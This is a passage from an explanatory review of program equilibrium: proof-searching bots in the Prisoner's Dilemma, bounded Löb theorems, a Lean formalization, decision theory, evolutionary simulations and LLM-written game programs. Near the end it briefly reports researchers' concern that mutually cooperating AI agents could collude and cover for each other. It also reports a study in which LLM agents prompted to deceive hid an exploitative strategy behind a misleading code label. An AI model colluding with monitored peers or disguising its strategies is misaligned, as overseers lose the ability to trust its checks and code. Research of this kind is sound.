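The programs in the 2022 paper look for proofs by trying every string of printable characters in alphabetical order. With 100 such characters, finding a 50-character proof could take about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Oesterheld had argued that simulation is more efficient, and by this measure it is, because two copies of the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 need only ten runs each on average.

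Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If each program tries the proof of mutual cooperation first, both finish in a fraction of a second. They argue that a well-designed verifier could outperform simulation by starting with the hypotheses that would cut short the loop of programs reasoning about each other. They conjecture that two such programs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, using the search heuristics of existing proof software.

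This answers the objection in principle, but it requires knowing which proof to try first. That is easy for two copies of a known program and harder when strangers wrote the code, and the paper acknowledges a trade-off between speed and freedom of implementation. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues still found it impractical to complete the searches, and they established how their programs behave by proving theorems about them instead of running them.

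### A proof system built for symmetry

One of the ten open problems Critch and colleagues left is what happens when FairBot(k) meets CUPOD(k). They conjectured that FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they could not make an argument from the programs' apparent symmetry work. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so a statement and its mirror image might need proofs of different lengths.

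Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by designing a proof system, S, that treats the two actions alike. S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Each program's name in S is also built from these constants, so swapping them turns the name of FairBot(k) into the name of CUPOD(k). If the names were plain numbers, the swap would leave them unchanged.

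The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The result is still a proof. The rules of logic don't depend on which constant appears, the axioms of arithmetic don't mention either one, and S includes the extra axiom in both orders. The length is unchanged too, because every symbol counts as one.
2. FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that FairBot(k) defects against it. Exchanging the constants turns each of these statements into the other, so by step 1 either both have proofs of at most k symbols or neither does.
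3. If both searches succeed, FairBot(k) cooperates and CUPOD(k) defects. If both fail, FairBot(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.
4. The first case is impossible. FairBot(k) would be acting on a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and S proves only true statements.

So for every k, FairBot(k) defects and gets 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0. But this is a theorem about S, and the argument does not apply unchanged to a proof system that treats the actions differently.

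Duclaux and colleagues formalized S and their theorems in Lean. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and Lean's kernel checked them. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library needs to inspect only ten definitions. About 96,000 of the lines deal with how much work it takes to check a proof, which the 2022 paper had assumed to be proportional to the proof's length. For S, the formalization proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. This bound is enough because step 4 of the bounded Löb proof only requires checking a proof of (log k)² symbols, which gives a bound of order (log k)³². √k eventually exceeds this, but with these cut-offs k must have nearly 180 digits, even ignoring constants.

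The same tools exposed a mistake in the 2022 paper. DIMCID(k) defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked "easy", Critch and colleagues answered that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot. But if there is a proof that DIMCID(k) defects, then "I cooperate" is provably false, which makes the whole statement provably true, so DIMCID(k) defects whatever its opponent does. By the bounded Löb theorem, it therefore defects against any given program, including CooperateBot, once k is large enough. This also settles another of the ten problems by showing that FairBot(k) and DIMCID(k) defect against each other.

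### Proving that a search failed

All the results so far that rest on Löb's theorem concern searches that succeed. A successful search is easy to certify by checking the proof it found, but certifying that a search failed requires ruling out every proof up to the limit, which may take more symbols than the limit allows.

A limited search for proofs must miss a true statement in at least one case. One example is a program that searches for a proof in S, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Such a proof would make the program cooperate, so its conclusion would be false. S proves only true statements, so no such proof exists and the program defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof in S of at most k symbols.

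In general, how long a certificate of failure must be depends on what Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, S cannot prove that there is no contradiction at any length. But S can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. The open question is how long the proof of Con(n) must be. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that it needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that decides whether about n symbols are enough.

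This matters for PrudentBot. Another of the ten problems asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Such a program is easy to define. PrudentBot(k) cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most k symbols, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It is harder to say whether this program does what PrudentBot is supposed to do.

When PrudentBot(k) meets its own copy, it has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. So PrudentBot(k) needs a proof, in at most k symbols, that a search of k symbols fails. A contradiction can be extended in a few lines to a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof also rules out any contradiction of nearly k symbols. If the proof PrudentBot(k) needs did fit in k symbols, S could therefore prove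 Con(n), for n just below k, in only slightly more than k symbols. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using the stronger system PA+1 for this check. Duclaux and colleagues write that when searches are limited, the only substitute for a stronger system is a larger limit, and their PrudentBot(k) uses k for both checks.

For large k, the payoffs depend on the certificate as follows, with PrudentBot(k)'s first:

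| Opponent | Certificate fits in k symbols | Certificate does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot(k)** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If S has no proof of Con(n) that is about n symbols long, then PrudentBot(k) defects against both FairBot(k) and itself, and loses the advantage it was designed to have. Showing that it cooperates with them would require finding consistency proofs of about that length.

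The same problem arises with other programs. One searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD(k), and cooperates unless it finds one. It cooperates with FairBot(k) only because this search fails, so FairBot(k) may be unable to prove that it cooperates, and may defect. The largest library that Duclaux and colleagues study has 12 programs, not including PrudentBot. Of the 78 possible pairings, 69 have a proved outcome and nine depend on certificates of this kind. One of the nine is another problem from 2022, CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the case where CUPOD(k) defects and CIMCIC(k) cooperates. The other three outcomes remain possible, and which one occurs depends on which certificates fit within the proof limit.

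## Would rational agents choose such programs?

In a program game, a person decides which program to submit, and the program then outputs an action. Standard game theory covers the person's decision, because a program game is an ordinary game with programs in place of actions. It is harder to say what the program should output if it is itself a rational agent and its opponent has already read its code.

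### Choosing a program

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action whose causal effects are best. An agent's choice of program affects what the opponent's program does, because the opponent's program reads the code and acts on it. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Against FairBot, DefectBot earns 1 and another FairBot earns 2. A causal reasoner who expects to face FairBot would therefore submit FairBot too.

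The choice depends on what the opponent is likely to submit. Compared with DefectBot, FairBot earns one point less against CooperateBot, one point more against FairBot, and the same against DefectBot. If those are the only three possible opponents, FairBot is a better choice than DefectBot whenever the opponent is more likely to be FairBot than CooperateBot.

### Two FairBots in separate rooms

Critch describes a case where causal reasoning seems to go wrong. Two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their actions at the same moment. The first decides to cooperate after proving that the second will cooperate, but before the second has printed anything. What the second prints therefore has no effect on the first. By causal reasoning, the second should print "defect", because the first will cooperate anyway and defecting would earn 3 instead of 2.

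But FairBot is unexploitable, so no program can get a payoff of 3 against it. If the second program were a defector, the first would find no proof that it cooperates and would defect too. Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's source code, and compares the case to Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the player does now can change the contents, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000, while a player who takes only the closed box gets $1 million.

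Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 to deal with such cases. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that leads to the best result, given that the same output appears wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the player's function, so the theory tells the player to take one box.

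The two theories disagree about what would happen if the second FairBot defected. A causal reasoner holds the first program's action fixed and expects a payoff of 3. A functional reasoner supposes that the first program's proof search would also have turned out differently and expects 1. Cooperating earns 2, so only the functional reasoner cooperates.

This gives functional decision theory less support than it may seem to, because FairBot does not follow that theory either. It follows a fixed rule that does not depend on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gave each player 0 instead of 2, two FairBots would still cooperate, even though mutual defection would give each player 1.

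A causal decision theorist can also accept everything Critch proves. On this view, the only real decision was the designer's choice of program, and causal reasoning favoured FairBot at that point. The running program makes no choice, because its code already determines its output. FairBot's guarantee depends on the opponent's computer running the code correctly. If a hardware fault made the second computer print "defect", the first would still cooperate, and the second player would get a payoff of 3.

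The case is a stronger argument against building causal reasoning into the program itself. A program that treats its opponent's action as fixed always defects, because defecting scores one point more whatever the opponent does. FairBot then defects against it, and each player gets 1. This gives a designer who reasons causally a reason to submit a program that doesn't treat its opponent's action as fixed.

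It is not obvious how to write a program that weighs payoffs and still cooperates with FairBot. Such a program has to work out what would follow from each of its possible outputs, including the ones it will not produce. Ordinary logical implication is not enough because a false statement implies anything, which is why DIMCID(k) defects even against CooperateBot. Functional decision theory needs a meaning for "if I cooperated" that avoids this problem. FairBot avoids it by searching only for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

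### Should a rational player exploit weak opponents?

An older argument for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that the players are alike. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. As Howard explained it, the players are in the same situation and will reach the same decision, so each should compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

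The economist Ken Binmore, who in 1987 considered games between machines that exchange their code, objected to this kind of reasoning. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argued that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and that rationality includes "the capacity to exploit bad play". According to Barasz and colleagues, his analysis rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

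Proof-based programs answer part of this objection. FairBot does not assume that its opponent reasons as it does, and PrudentBot also exploits CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend that exploitation with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate by spreading it.

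Barasz and colleagues are cautious about what their theorems imply. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the computations might be intractably long. They see only a slight analogy with people's ability to read each other. Governments and corporations may be closer, but they do not think the results apply straightforwardly there either.

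### Which equilibrium would a population reach?

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the program game, so Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population would reach if successful programs became more common.

They used eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot(k) and CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The other four simulate the opponent against simple test programs:

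- **TitForTatBot** does whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot.
- **DBot** does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot.
- **OBot** cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent.

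The payoffs differ from the standard ones. Mutual cooperation still pays 2 each and a lone defector still gets 3, but mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator loses 1. For large k, the program in each row earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | FairBot(k) | CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
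| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| **FairBot(k)** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD(k)** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The entries with asterisks depend on whether a proof that a search failed can fit within the search's own limit, which is an unsolved question. The table assumes it cannot. If it can, all four entries become 2.

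Players may also choose between programs at random. With that allowed, the equilibria fall into three groups:

- **Full cooperation.** Each player uses FairBot(k), either alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both. Each earns 2.
- **Partial cooperation.** Each player uses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. They both cooperate 11/18 of the time, and each earns 1.5 on average.
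- **Full defection.** Each player uses DefectBot, possibly mixed with OBot. Each earns 0.

FairBot(k) is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. This minimum follows from the table. Let c and t be the probabilities of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against TitForTatBot or FairBot(k), so 3c must be at most 2, or a player would gain by switching to DefectBot. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing against FairBot(k), so 2c + 3t must also be at most 2. Together these conditions limit c + t to 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for FairBot(k).

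Duclaux and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations from 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations. Programs met at random, and a program's share grew whenever it earned more than the population average. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. FairBot(k) survived in every one, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955. FairBot(k) has an early advantage because it earns an average of 15/8 in an evenly mixed population, more than any other program in the table.

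The result changes only slightly under other assumptions. If the four uncertain entries are set to 2, two more partially cooperative equilibria appear and 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation. The rest are still defecting when the simulation ends.

Duclaux and colleagues also added two hostile programs. One cooperates with everything except the exact text of FairBot(k), so DefectBot earns 3 against it and FairBot(k) earns 0. With both included, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The figure returned to 100 per cent after they added two more programs that search for proofs. One was CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It treats the original eight programs exactly as FairBot(k) does, but the hostile program cooperates with it because its text is different.

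These simulations leave out chance, which could make cooperation less stable than it is in them. In a fully cooperative population, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot earn as much as FairBot(k), so random drift could push FairBot(k)'s share below 1/9. DefectBot or OBot would then earn more than 2 and begin to spread.

### What if programs only partly know their opponents?

So far, each program has been given the exact program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability for each possible opponent. For each candidate, their version of FairBot(k) searches for a proof that the candidate will cooperate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which they call its caution. This program is exploitable, because the real opponent may be one of the less likely candidates.

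Cooperation requires some knowledge of the opponent. If players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, anyone facing a cooperator can switch to defecting without being noticed. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome when players do not randomise.

They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits. The information took two forms. With behavioural signals, programs that act alike are hard to tell apart, and with code-based signals, programs with similar source code are. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

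| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code-based signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where populations cycled without settling and mutual cooperation averaged about 20 per cent. At a caution of 1, only full transparency is enough, because any doubt leaves some probability that the other player is a program such as DefectBot.

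The sharp thresholds depend on assuming that a proof of a failed search is too long to fit within the limit. If such proofs do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency rises. Duclaux and colleagues see such cooperation between AI agents as possible collusion, because agents meant to check one another could instead cover for each other.

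### Programs written by language models

In these simulations the researchers chose the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them.

The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs. Twelve models read 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88 per cent of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84 per cent after they replaced all names with meaningless strings.

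In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs for ten successive matches. Each match was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with scores of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Before writing a new program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other's current code as they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score cooperatively, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their score. They ran each pairing ten times.

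All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited those agents moderately, but the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

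The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. In one match a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and to disguise this in the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximise their score always took over.

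This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because in a ten-round match a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards versions of tit for tat.

A smaller experiment tested code comparison more directly. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so some of this cooperation may not have come from comparing code.

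In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other's source code, using the game's results and error messages as feedback. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results were unstable in a task where two players gather food together. The players' interests coincided in all of these tasks, so neither had the incentive to defect that defines the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model read the other player's code when writing each program, but the finished programs did not read each other's code.
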